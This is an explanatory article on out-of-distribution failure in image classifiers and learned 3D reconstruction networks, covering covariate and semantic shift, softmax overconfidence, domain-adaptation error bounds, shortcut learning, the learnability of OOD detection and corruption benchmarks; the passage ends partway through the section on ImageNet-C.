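# Out-of-distribution failure in learned vision systems: image classification and 3D reconstruction

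## What it means for an image to fall outside the training distribution

Out-of-distribution failure is an error that a machine-learning model makes on an input unlike those it learned from. In computer vision, the input is one or more photographs, and the model is usually a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (weights) that training fits to a collection of example images. Those images come from a particular mix of cameras, places and seasons. The training distribution describes which kinds of images that mix produces and how often. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an image that the same mix would hardly ever produce.

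The type of failure depends on the task. In image classification, a network assigns a photograph to categories from a fixed list. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows photographs of cows with the tags that ClarifAI, a commercial recognition service, gave them. For a cow on a pasture, the service returned "Cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags fit the scene but omitted the cow: "No Person", "Water", "Beach", "Outdoors" and "Seashore", all with scores of 0.97 or above.

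A hedge causes a different problem in 3D reconstruction, or photogrammetry, which recovers the shape of a scene from ordinary photographs. Zhong, Coombes and Liu (2026), in *Visibility-Aware Reference Generation for Benchmarking Visual 3D Reconstruction in Vegetation-Rich Environments*, tested several networks that turn photographs directly into 3D points. They ran the networks "zero-shot", without training them on the new data, on the BotanicGarden dataset of camera and laser recordings. The networks returned dense, continuous ground, paths and vegetation, but in some views they duplicated a hedge or trunk. Older geometric methods left most of the scene blank, and with some software components they produced no usable result on three to five of the ten sequences. These gaps are easy to see, but a duplicated hedge is harder to notice because it looks like a real one.

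### What a good test score covers

Training starts from n example images x₁ … xₙ with correct answers y₁ … yₙ. A loss function L puts a number on how wrong each output is, and the training procedure adjusts the weights of the model h to make the average loss small:

R̂(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This average is the empirical risk. The developer wants a small true risk, R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)], which is the average loss over everything the source P could produce. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual justification for minimising the empirical risk, which is that it converges to the true risk given enough examples drawn independently from P. A network flexible enough to memorise its examples can still have a low empirical risk and a high true risk, so developers hold back a test set and measure the error there. For a finished model, this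 gives a good estimate of the true error rate. If the measured rate is 19% on 10,000 independent test images, its standard error is about 0.4 percentage points.

A test set drawn from P estimates the model's average error on images from P. If the model, once in use, receives images from another source P′, the relevant average is the one under P′, and the test set is informative about it only to the extent that P and P′ overlap. How often each kind of image appears also matters. If one training photograph in 100,000 shows a cow on a beach, a classifier can misclassify every such photograph and add only 0.001 percentage points to its error rate.

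Beery and colleagues measured the difference between the two kinds of test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained a classifier on photographs from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on photographs from other days at those sites and from nine new sites. The error rate was 19% at the old sites and 41% at the new ones. Neither test set contained training photographs, and the mix of species was similar, so the new surroundings probably caused the extra errors. Cropping the images to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the new sites was still more than double the rate at the old ones.

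A fixed camera repeatedly photographs the same background, which a classifier can use as a clue to the species. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, says this is why scores from familiar sites overstate how well a classifier works elsewhere, and cites a Canadian experiment in which accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training sites to 68.7% at unseen ones. The problem persists in newer networks. Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SatoyamaCT*, found a regional gap of 16 to 27 percentage points in Japanese camera-trap images with all four pretrained networks they tried, although their regions also differ in whether the cameras recorded photographs or video.

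*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to the training distribution. The interesting cases are those like the cow, where a person would say that the training images contained everything the model needed.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Write P(X) for the distribution of images and P(Y|X) for the distribution of correct answers given an image, with a prime for the same quantities in use. Covariate shift means that the images change and the correct answer for a given image does not:

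P′(X) ≠ P(X), while P′(Y|X) = P(Y|X)

The cow on the beach is an example, since it is still a cow. Tamang and colleagues give another, in which the training photographs show a dog in front of grass and the test photograph shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background.

In semantic shift the new images show classes that were absent from training. If 𝒴 is the list of classes the model can choose from, then

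P′(Y ∉ 𝒴) > 0, while P(Y ∉ 𝒴) = 0

A classifier whose only labels are "dog" and "cat" has no correct label for an image of a fox. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a kangaroo entering the path of a driving system trained on city streets.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write semantic shift as P′(Y) ≠ P(Y), while Tamang and colleagues write it as a change in P(Y|X). Taken literally, the first formula would also cover a change in how often known classes appear, such as a winter with unusually many foxes for a classifier that has a fox category. Classes absent from training are the harder problem, because the best a model can do is decline to answer, whereas under covariate shift it should normally give the right answer. Yang and colleagues note exceptions such as medical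 imaging, where a developer may prefer a model that refuses everything unlike its training data, whether or not the disease is familiar.

Reconstruction has no list of classes. Every motionless scene has some shape, so a hedge that is new to the network counts as covariate shift. The images are harder, but the rule for what is correct stays the same. However, P(Y|X) can also change where the images leave the geometry ambiguous, because the best guess then depends on which scenes are common. For example, a photograph of a model railway can look almost exactly like a photograph of a real one, but at the common H0 scale the correct distances differ by a factor of 87.

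### Outside relative to what

Whether an image is out of distribution depends on the network's training set, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. An image of a hedge may be out of distribution for a network trained on living rooms but not for one trained on gardens. Valdenegro-Toro adds that outsiders often do not know what large models were trained on. The doubled hedges illustrate this difficulty. Zhong and colleagues trace them to estimates of depth and camera position that are slightly inconsistent from frame to frame, but this does not establish how much vegetation was in the networks' training data.

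The kind of shift also depends on the task. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that people define the task and that it is not inherent in the data. Suppose a classifier's training photographs include many dogs but no poodles. A photograph of a poodle is a covariate shift if the classifier has to tell dogs from cats, because "dog" is still the right answer. If it has to name the breed, the same photograph is a semantic shift, because every breed it can choose is wrong. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) distinguishes "in-task" from "in-distribution" data and reports data that were in-task but not in-distribution.

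Whether an image falls outside the training distribution also depends on the level at which it is described. Nearly every photograph is new at the pixel level, since even two frames taken a second apart differ in most of their values. Images therefore have to be compared by coarser features, such as texture, the objects present or the position of the camera. An image can be familiar in one of these respects and new in another, as when a drone photographs familiar garden plants from an unfamiliar angle. Researchers choose different levels, often without saying so. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some reserve the term OOD for entirely new classes, while others include changes of style or context.

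A model can answer correctly on an out-of-distribution (OOD) image and err on a familiar one. Beery and colleagues' classifier, for example, was still right 59% of the time at the new camera sites. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) observes that in the usual evaluations, the label "OOD" depends only on the task and the training data, not on the model being tested.

### Logits, softmax and the forced choice

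The last layer of a typical classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the classes are cow, deer and horse, and their logits are 8, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, about 2,991, gives probabilities of 0.997, 0.002 and 0.001. Most software reports the largest probability as the confidence score, which is meant to indicate how likely the answer is to be right.

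Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from logits of 8, 2 and 1 gives −2, −8 and −9, but the probabilities do not change, because the factor exp(−10) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Logits are commonly, if loosely, read as evidence for each class. On that reading, an image with strong evidence for a cow and an image with hardly any evidence for any class can both be classified as a cow with probability 0.997.

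The probabilities also have to add up to 1 across the listed classes, which do not include "none of these". With K classes, the top probability can never fall below 1/K, and one class always ranks first unless there is an exact tie. Valdenegro-Toro calls the underlying premise the closed-set assumption, under which a model trained on cats and dogs classifies images as if the world contained only cats and dogs.

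Dividing all logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax can make the probabilities less extreme. With T = 4, the probability in the example drops from 0.997 to about 0.72. The order of the classes stays the same, so temperature changes how confident the prediction looks without changing the predicted class.

Not every classifier works this way. The scores in the beach photograph add up to far more than 1, so they cannot come from a single softmax over all the tags. A tagger that scores each tag separately can report nothing, as it in effect did with the cow. A softmax classifier cannot, because its scores must sum to 1. Softmax confidence can still be useful on strange images, since a network may produce nearly equal logits for them. Whether it does depends on how training affected the logits for such images, not on the softmax formula.

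### From photographs to geometry

Classical photogrammetry works from explicit equations. Its first half, structure from motion (SfM), finds small distinctive patches, called features, in each photograph and matches them across photographs. A filtering step throws out matches that no single pair of camera positions could explain. The program then adds one camera at a time and triangulates: a point visible from two known positions lies where the two lines of sight cross. Finally, bundle adjustment refines all cameras Cᵢ and points Xⱼ together by minimising

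Σ ‖π(Cᵢ, Xⱼ) − xᵢⱼ‖²

where π(Cᵢ, Xⱼ) is the pixel at which camera i ought to record point j, and xᵢⱼ is the pixel at which the feature actually appeared. The result is a set of camera positions and a sparse cloud of points.

Multi-view stereo (MVS), the second half, takes those cameras as given. It looks for a match for nearly every pixel, computes a depth for each, and fuses the depths into a dense surface. The open-source program COLMAP does both halves. *Review of Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that each stage relies on the one before. A matching failure at the start can therefore ruin the whole reconstruction.

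The simplest case shows how a match becomes a distance. Put two identical cameras side by side, pointing the same way, a distance B apart, with focal length f measured in pixels. A point at depth Z and sideways position X lands at fX/Z in the left image and at f(X − B)/Z in the right one. The difference between the two is the disparity d = fB/Z, and therefore

Z = fB/d

With a focal length f = 1,000 pixels and a baseline B = 10 cm, a disparity of 20 pixels means a depth of 5 m. If the software mistakenly matches a leaf to its neighbour and gets a disparity of 25 pixels, the formula gives 4 m, which is also a plausible depth. Matching errors change the depth more for distant points. At 20 m the disparity is only 5 pixels, so an error of one pixel moves the point to 25 m or to about 17 m.

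Feed-forward reconstruction models replace most of these steps with one learned mapping from photographs to geometry. DUSt3R, the first of these models, takes two images. *A Comparison of Multi-View Stereo Methods for Photogrammetric 3D Reconstruction* (Li, Vosselman and Nex, 2026) describes how a shared encoder processes both images, a decoder exchanges information between them, and two output heads each produce a point map, which gives a 3D coordinate for every pixel. Both maps use the first camera's coordinate frame, so the cameras' relative position can be computed from them. Larger collections need a separate step to align the pairs. VGGT, a later model, takes from one to hundreds of images and returns cameras, depth maps and point maps in a single pass.

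Both networks rely on whatever geometry their weights encode, along with regularities of the training scenes, rather than solving the triangulation equations for each new scene. Zhang and colleagues mention the flatness of surfaces and the typical distance of the sky as examples of these regularities. This is why such models can fill in a white wall on which SfM finds no features. Everything said above about averages also applies to these models, though they predict cameras and points rather than a label such as "cow".

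Goo, Zeng and colleagues, in *Exploring modern end-to-end AI-based multi-view 3D reconstruction*, call the classical methods "scene-agnostic" and describe the end-to-end methods' generalisation as weak and dependent on training data. They are right about the end-to-end methods, but "scene-agnostic" slightly overstates how well the classical ones generalise. Triangulation is valid in any scene, but matching needs non-repeating texture, which foliage often lacks. Many SfM programs now also use learned feature matchers, which have their own training distributions.

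### Silent and visible failure

A visible failure is one that the user can recognise from the output itself, such as a refusal, an error message or a hole in the 3D model. A silent failure is a wrong output with no sign that it is wrong. For example, a classifier fails silently when it labels a fox "dog" with a confidence of 0.99. A confidence of 0.40 would at least hint at the error, provided that somebody looked at the number.

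Classical reconstruction tends to fail visibly because it keeps only points that several photographs support, leaving gaps where there are too few matches. A feed-forward network gives every pixel a position whether or not the images determine one, and its mistakes have the same texture and density as the rest of the model. Automatic filters that compare frames can also miss a mistake such as a duplicated hedge, because the hedge is internally consistent. These are only tendencies, since wrong matches can leave stray points in an SfM model, and a feed-forward network can assign low confidence to a region it has got wrong. Whether an error goes unnoticed also depends on the user. Someone who knows the garden will spot the second hedge at once, but a surveyor who has never been there may well put it on the map.

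### The measures

For a classifier, accuracy is the share of right answers. For a reconstruction, it is how close the reconstructed points lie to the true surface, usually given as an average distance, so a smaller number is better. Completeness is how much of the true surface the reconstruction covers. Papers report it either as the average distance from the true surface to the nearest reconstructed point or as the percentage of the surface with a reconstructed point within some tolerance. Both measures are needed, because a program that returns only ten perfect points has excellent accuracy and almost no completeness, while adding a second hedge that doesn't exist worsens accuracy without changing completeness. For stereo pairs, the common measure is endpoint error, the average difference in pixels between predicted and true disparity. By the formula above, the same endpoint error means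 a much larger depth error in metres for distant surfaces than for near ones.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Like a test score, it is an average over some distribution of images, and Valdenegro-Toro warns that good calibration on one dataset does not guarantee it on another.

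An OOD detector is a rule that gives each input a score for strangeness and flags the high ones. AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random familiar one. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. FPR95 fixes a threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and reports the share of OOD inputs that get through as well, so lower is better. (The name, "false positive rate", makes sense once one knows that Yang and colleagues, like most of the field, count familiar images as the positives.)

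Neither number depends on how rare strange images are, but their rarity matters to a user because it affects what share of alarms are false. Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 40% processes 1,000 familiar images and 10 strange ones in a day. On average, it catches 6 of the strange images and also flags 50 of the familiar ones, so 50 of its 56 alarms are false.

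## Theory: why training leaves behaviour on unfamiliar images open

Beery and colleagues could measure their classifier's 41% error rate at the new camera sites because they had correct labels for those photographs. A developer about to release a model rarely has labels from the places where customers will use it. Learning theory offers a few guarantees that need fewer labels, and several proofs that no guarantee exists without further assumptions.

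### A bound on the error in a new place

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let R(h) and R′(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on the training source P and the new source P′. Let H be a family of classifiers, such as all networks that share one architecture and differ only in their weights. For every h in H,

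R′(h) ≤ R(h) + ½ d(P, P′) + λ

R(h) is the ordinary test error. The best joint error, λ, is the smallest sum R(g) + R′(g) that any single classifier g in the family achieves. The divergence d(P, P′) measures how much more two classifiers in the family can disagree on one source than on the other:

d(P, P′) = 2 max |P(g₁(X) ≠ g₂(X)) − P′(g₁(X) ≠ g₂(X))|

where the maximum runs over all pairs g₁, g₂ in H.

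To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. On the new source, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree on the new source at most ½ d more often than on the old one. On the old source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at a rate of at most R(h) + R(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound. Ben-David and colleagues state it for two classes, but the same argument works for more.

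Computing λ requires labels from the new place. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well in both places, so training on the old images alone cannot be expected to produce one that does well in the new place. Semantic shift raises λ directly. If 10% of the new photographs show a species missing from the list of labels, every classifier gets them wrong, so λ is at least 0.1.

Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled photographs, but for large networks it is usually very high. Suppose the new site's camera gives its photographs a slightly bluer tint. A flexible family will contain two networks that agree on every old photograph and disagree on every new one. Then d = 2, and for a classifier with a test error of 5%, the bound guarantees only that the error at the new site is at most 105%, plus λ. This is uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg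 (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that this happens whenever the family can tell the two sources apart perfectly. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) notes that computing the divergence exactly is also intractable, because it requires a maximum over all pairs of models.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds of this general type and found that none of the original papers had fully computed its own bound. They then computed four bounds on handwritten digits with changed backgrounds and on X-rays. All four came out above 1, which made them uninformative. Some became informative when the researchers used part of the training data to find starting weights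 and made the bound depend on how far the remaining training moved those weights.

Their tightest computable bound also assumed overlap, meaning that every image the new source can produce could also have come from the training source. The bound gives each training image the weight P′(x)/P(x). If cows on beaches make up one in 100,000 training photographs and one in ten of the new ones, each such training photograph gets a weight of 10,000. A training set of 100,000 images would contain about one of them, so the estimate for a tenth of the new images would depend on a single photograph. The assumption can hold, then, and still be of little help with out-of-distribution images.

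Rosenfeld and Garg get much smaller error bounds by considering one trained classifier instead of a whole family. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on the old images and disagree with it on unlabelled new ones. If the first classifier's test error is 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old images and 30% of the new ones, the bound on its error on the new images is 5 + 30 − 2 = 33%, plus a small allowance for sampling. This assumes that the correct labels are no worse for the classifier than the critic's labels, which is plausible because the correct labels were not chosen to make this particular network fail. In their image experiments, the bound held almost without exception, even where accuracy dropped by as much as 70%. Rosenfeld and Garg also say that no bound of this kind is possible without some assumption.

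Two papers from 2025 address how the critic is trained. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, observe that some images could have come from either source, so training pushes the critic to agree and disagree on them at once. They discount the disagreement on such images, which gave tighter bounds on real datasets that remained reliable. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* examines the formulas that researchers use to train critics. A formula is Bayes inconsistent if minimising it need not produce the largest possible disagreement, and a critic that falls too far short of that maximum makes the bound too optimistic.

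### Confidence far from the data

A bound on the error rate does not determine how confident the network will be when it is wrong. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved a result about this confidence for networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant.

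According to the theorem, multiplying all the values of almost any input x by a growing factor α makes the softmax confidence in one of the classes tend to 1. This requires that no region gives two classes exactly the same linear part, which the paper describes as a very weak condition.

The result follows from tracking αx as α increases from zero. Each region is convex, so the path cannot leave a region and return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the path eventually stays in one. There, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, with vₖ and aₖ fixed. The logit of the class with the largest vₖ · x eventually exceeds all the others, by an amount that grows linearly with α. Softmax depends only on these differences, so its top probability approaches 1.

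The simplest case is a two-class network with no added constants (biases) in any layer. Multiplying its input by ten makes the picture ten times as bright, changes nothing else in it, and multiplies the logits by ten. Logits of 2 and 1 give a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, and logits of 20 and 10 give 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰) = 0.99995. A softmax temperature of 4 would lower the larger confidence to 0.92, but multiplying the original input by 40 instead of 10 would bring it back to 0.99995.

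Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to real images, because pixel values have a maximum, so images cannot get arbitrarily bright. To test how much of the effect remains, they scaled random noise images and found the smallest factor α at which an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, 98.7% to 99.9% of them, depending on the training set, still received a confidence above 95%.

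These images are valid but strange. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values are at full brightness, so the picture is nearly white with coloured specks. Actual photographs had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.74 on photographs of classrooms. None of its ten labels fits a house number or a classroom, so its confidence on those photographs would ideally have been near 0.1.

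The theorem also depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored examples, assign nearly equal probability to every class when an input is far from the data. Transformers, the type of network used in DUSt3R and VGGT, generally use curved activation functions and rescale their internal values, so the proof does not cover them either.

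### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a tendency that looks like the opposite. As inputs became less like the training data, network outputs often moved towards the "optimal constant solution", the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, this is the set of class frequencies in the training data, so each of ten equally common classes would get 0.1.

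They tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. The unfamiliar images included blurred faces, sketches of objects that appeared as photographs in training, and skin lesions from patients in another country. They used a separate simple classifier to measure how easy it was to tell the unfamiliar images from the training images. The easier they were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the constant.

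Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming numbers by a matrix of weights and adds biases. After training, the matrices respond strongly only in the few directions where the features of training images tend to lie. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues computed the output from the biases alone, it was close to the optimal constant.

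They also proved part of this for simplified deep ReLU networks. Training pushes each layer's weight matrix towards responding to a single direction, and any input whose features have little component in that direction produces a small output. They did not prove that unfamiliar images have such features, but their measurements support this hypothesis.

Both results can be true of the same network. If the biases favour neither of two classes and a strange image adds a difference of only 0.1 between the logits, the confidence is 0.52. Multiplying the image's contribution by 100 raises the confidence to 0.99995, as expected from Hein's theorem, but no camera can produce that image. The drift is therefore usually the better guide for blurred or noisy photographs. Neither result helps much with the fox and the dog-and-cat classifier. A fox has fur, pointed ears and four legs, so its features probably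 match the network's weights quite well, and the classifier can be confident at normal brightness. The drift also failed to occur on adversarial images, which Kang and colleagues had altered to mislead the network. The features of these images grew larger instead of smaller.

The constant can look like a confident prediction. If 90% of a camera trap's training photographs show no animal, a model whose output has drifted all the way to the constant predicts "empty" with a probability of 0.9, regardless of what the photograph shows.

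A depth map may give no warning. For a network trained to minimise squared error, the optimal constant is the average of the training answers, and Kang and colleagues note that such a network gives no explicit measure of its uncertainty. If a pixel was 5 m away in half the training scenes and 20 m away in the other half, the average is 12.5 m, a distance that never occurred in training. If the network had instead learned disparity, with the stereo cameras described earlier, the two values would be 20 and 5 pixels. Their average is 12.5 pixels, which corresponds to 8 m.

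A network that has information about pixel positions would drift towards depth maps that match the average layout of its training scenes, perhaps a smooth ramp with near ground at the bottom and distant scenery at the top. A hedge would fade into this ramp. Without position information, the depth map would be closer to a flat wall. Kang and colleagues did not test depth maps, so this is an extrapolation from their results. A smooth ramp also does not resemble the duplicated hedges that Zhong and colleagues saw.

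### Many models fit the same photographs

One exception that Kang and colleagues report suggests another way for networks to go wrong. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when they blurred the faces, but gave higher ages when they added speckled noise. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

Geirhos and colleagues, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), call a rule a shortcut if it works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Suppose every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network can learn to classify by the animal's shape or by the colour of the ground. Both rules classify every image correctly, in the training set and in a test set from the same source. Distinguishing them requires an image that breaks the pattern, such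 as a cow on sand, and experiments with changed backgrounds use such images.

D'Amour and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), describe the same situation from the developer's side. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. The models may differ only in the random numbers that set their initial weights. A particular model misses the cow on the beach because it relies on a shortcut, and the developer could not have used the test set to pick a better model because the candidates scored equally well on it.

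The arithmetic is the same as in Ben-David's proof. Two classifiers that each have an error rate of 1% on the training source can disagree on at most 2% of its images, but they can disagree on every image from another source. More photographs from the training source would allow a more precise estimate of the error rates, but wouldn't show which classifier to use on the other source. Photographs of cows on sand would show this, but someone would have to think of collecting them.

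Shortcuts are also possible in reconstruction. Suppose all the training photographs come from a camera that points horizontally, 1.5 m above flat ground, with a focal length f of 1,000 pixels. A point on the ground that appears y pixels below the horizon is at a distance of

Z = f × 1.5 / y

so a point 100 pixels below the horizon is 15 m away. A network could learn this rule from single images, or it could learn to triangulate between photographs, and both would fit the training set perfectly. Now mount the camera 3 m up. The same pixel corresponds to a point 30 m away, but the rule still gives 15 m. All its distances along the ground are half what they should be, so the ground looks perfectly flat and the result has no visible defect.

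*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error of models that learn from several sources and must work on another. The bound includes the training error and a term for the distance between the sources' features. The paper points out that minimising the training error alone often leads to shortcuts that increase this distance term, so its training method penalises the distance as well. This lowers the upper bound but does not guarantee that the error itself falls.

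Another approach uses the freedom that training leaves on unfamiliar images. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* describes a method by Pagliardini and colleagues that trains several networks to agree on the training data and disagree on out-of-distribution data. If one network relies on the grass, this training pushes another to rely on something else. The method still needs examples of unfamiliar data, and it does not by itself show which network is right.

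### Whether a detector can be learned at all

A developer who cannot rule out wrong answers on unfamiliar images may still want to flag those images. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when an algorithm can learn to do this from familiar images alone. They consider a range of situations, each with one source of familiar images and one source of unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable over that range if a single algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the range.

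Detecting unfamiliar images is not learnable if the detector has to work in every possible situation. The main obstacle is that the sources of familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap, so the same image can come from either. A detector can avoid all mistakes on familiar images by accepting everything, or on unfamiliar images by rejecting everything, but it cannot do both when the sources overlap. The best compromise depends on how common the unfamiliar images are and where they overlap with the familiar ones, and the training set contains no information about either.

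Even when overlap is ruled out, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable for fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels with 256 levels per channel has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions, so this is of little practical help. With finitely many inputs and one familiar class, they also show that learnability requires the family of detectors to include almost every possible way of sorting the inputs into familiar and strange.

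Detection can be learnable over some narrower ranges of images. If there are finitely many possible sources of familiar images and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds: for each familiar source, one classifier must come close to the lowest possible error on the familiar images and, at the same time, on every kind of strange image in the range. Detection is also learnable when strange images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

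Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, answer part of this pessimism by relaxing the definition. Fang's requires a number of training images, fixed in advance, that is enough for every situation in the range. They also consider a weaker kind of learnability, in which some finite number is always enough but depends on the unknown source. Their results assume that familiar and strange images never overlap:

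| Further assumption | Is some finite number of images enough? | Can one fix the number in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates familiar from strange images | Yes | Yes, if the familiar images lie in a region of known, limited size |
| The density of familiar or of strange images varies smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| The familiar images fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
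| The region is convex and the familiar images have a density | Yes | No |

If a gap of size τ separates familiar images from strange ones, a detector can accept any image within τ of some training image and flag everything else. It never accepts a strange image, because every strange image is farther than τ from all the training images. It wrongly flags familiar images that have no close neighbour in the training set, but these errors become rarer as the training set grows.

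Without a gap or a similar assumption, even the weaker definition is hard to meet. If a share α of the images is strange, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every situation. For α = 10% this limit is 9%, just below the 10% error of a detector that never flags anything. The proof, which also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, uses a very simple family of detectors, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. A finite sample of acceptable numbers is not enough to identify the exception.

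Photographs lie in a region of limited size because their pixel values are bounded. But the developer would have to know τ without having seen the strange images, and in the worst case the number of training images needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because benchmark datasets have convenient properties, such as a gap between familiar and strange images. If so, a good benchmark result transfers to a garden only if the strange images there are also well separated from the familiar ones, and images of foxes and dogs may not be.

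Most detectors are also limited by reducing each image to a single score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends an earlier proof that, as long as different images can share a score, other sources of images exist with exactly the same distribution of scores as the familiar source. A test based on that score alone flags images from these sources exactly as often as familiar ones. For example, if the score is average brightness, a set of unfamiliar photographs can have exactly the same distribution of brightness as the familiar set. The proof shows only that such sources exist, and they may never occur in practice.

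*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes another problem, which affects detectors that keep adjusting themselves in use. Two different situations can produce identical streams of unlabelled scores, so no procedure that works without labels can tell them apart. In one, the familiar images have changed, as they might in autumn, and more of them get high scores. In the other, the familiar images have not changed, but strange images with equally high scores have joined them.

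Suppose a detector originally flagged 5% of familiar images, and 10% of incoming images now come from the high-scoring group. The detector now flags 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5% of the stream. If the cause is autumn, the threshold should rise until the detector flags 5% again, or about 34% of the images above the old threshold. If the cause is a new species, the same adjustment misses about two thirds of the strange images, all of which the old threshold would have caught. A person can determine which cause is responsible by labelling some of the flagged photographs.

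### One model and one image

An error bound of 33% on 1,000 new photographs allows about 330 mistakes but does not identify them. Bounding the error on a single photograph does not solve this. The error rate on one photograph is either 0 or 1, so any bound below 1 would prove that the network's answer is correct. That proof requires knowing the right answer or making an assumption strong enough to determine it.

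The results on confidence have a similar limit. Hein's theorem guarantees that some factor α makes a ReLU network almost certain, but finding that factor for a given image requires running the network. Kang and colleagues write that they cannot yet fully characterise when the drift occurs or how far it goes. Anyone with access to the network can see its output and confidence for a specific photograph. Checking whether the output is right requires an independent measurement of the scene, such as a laser scan of a hedge.

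## Experiments on image classifiers: changed images and withheld scene types

Learning theory places almost no limits on how a network with an excellent test score behaves on unfamiliar images. In practice, its behavior depends heavily on how those images differ from the training images. Some researchers alter the images or withhold part of the training data so that they know what the difference is. Others collect new photographs and count the errors. Most of this work uses ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

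### Noise, blur and snow

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by damaging ImageNet's validation photographs with software. It covers 15 kinds of damage, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The correct labels stay the same, so this is a covariate shift, and the undamaged photographs serve as the control. The benchmark's rules discourage training on these kinds of damage.

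For each corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates E over the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The network's score is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet gets 100% by definition, and the newer ResNet-50 gets 76.7%. On clean photographs, ResNet-50's error rate is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%, a ratio of 55%, so only part of the improvement carried over to damaged images. On damaged images, the ratio ranges from 57% for changed brightness to 89% for frosted-glass distortion.

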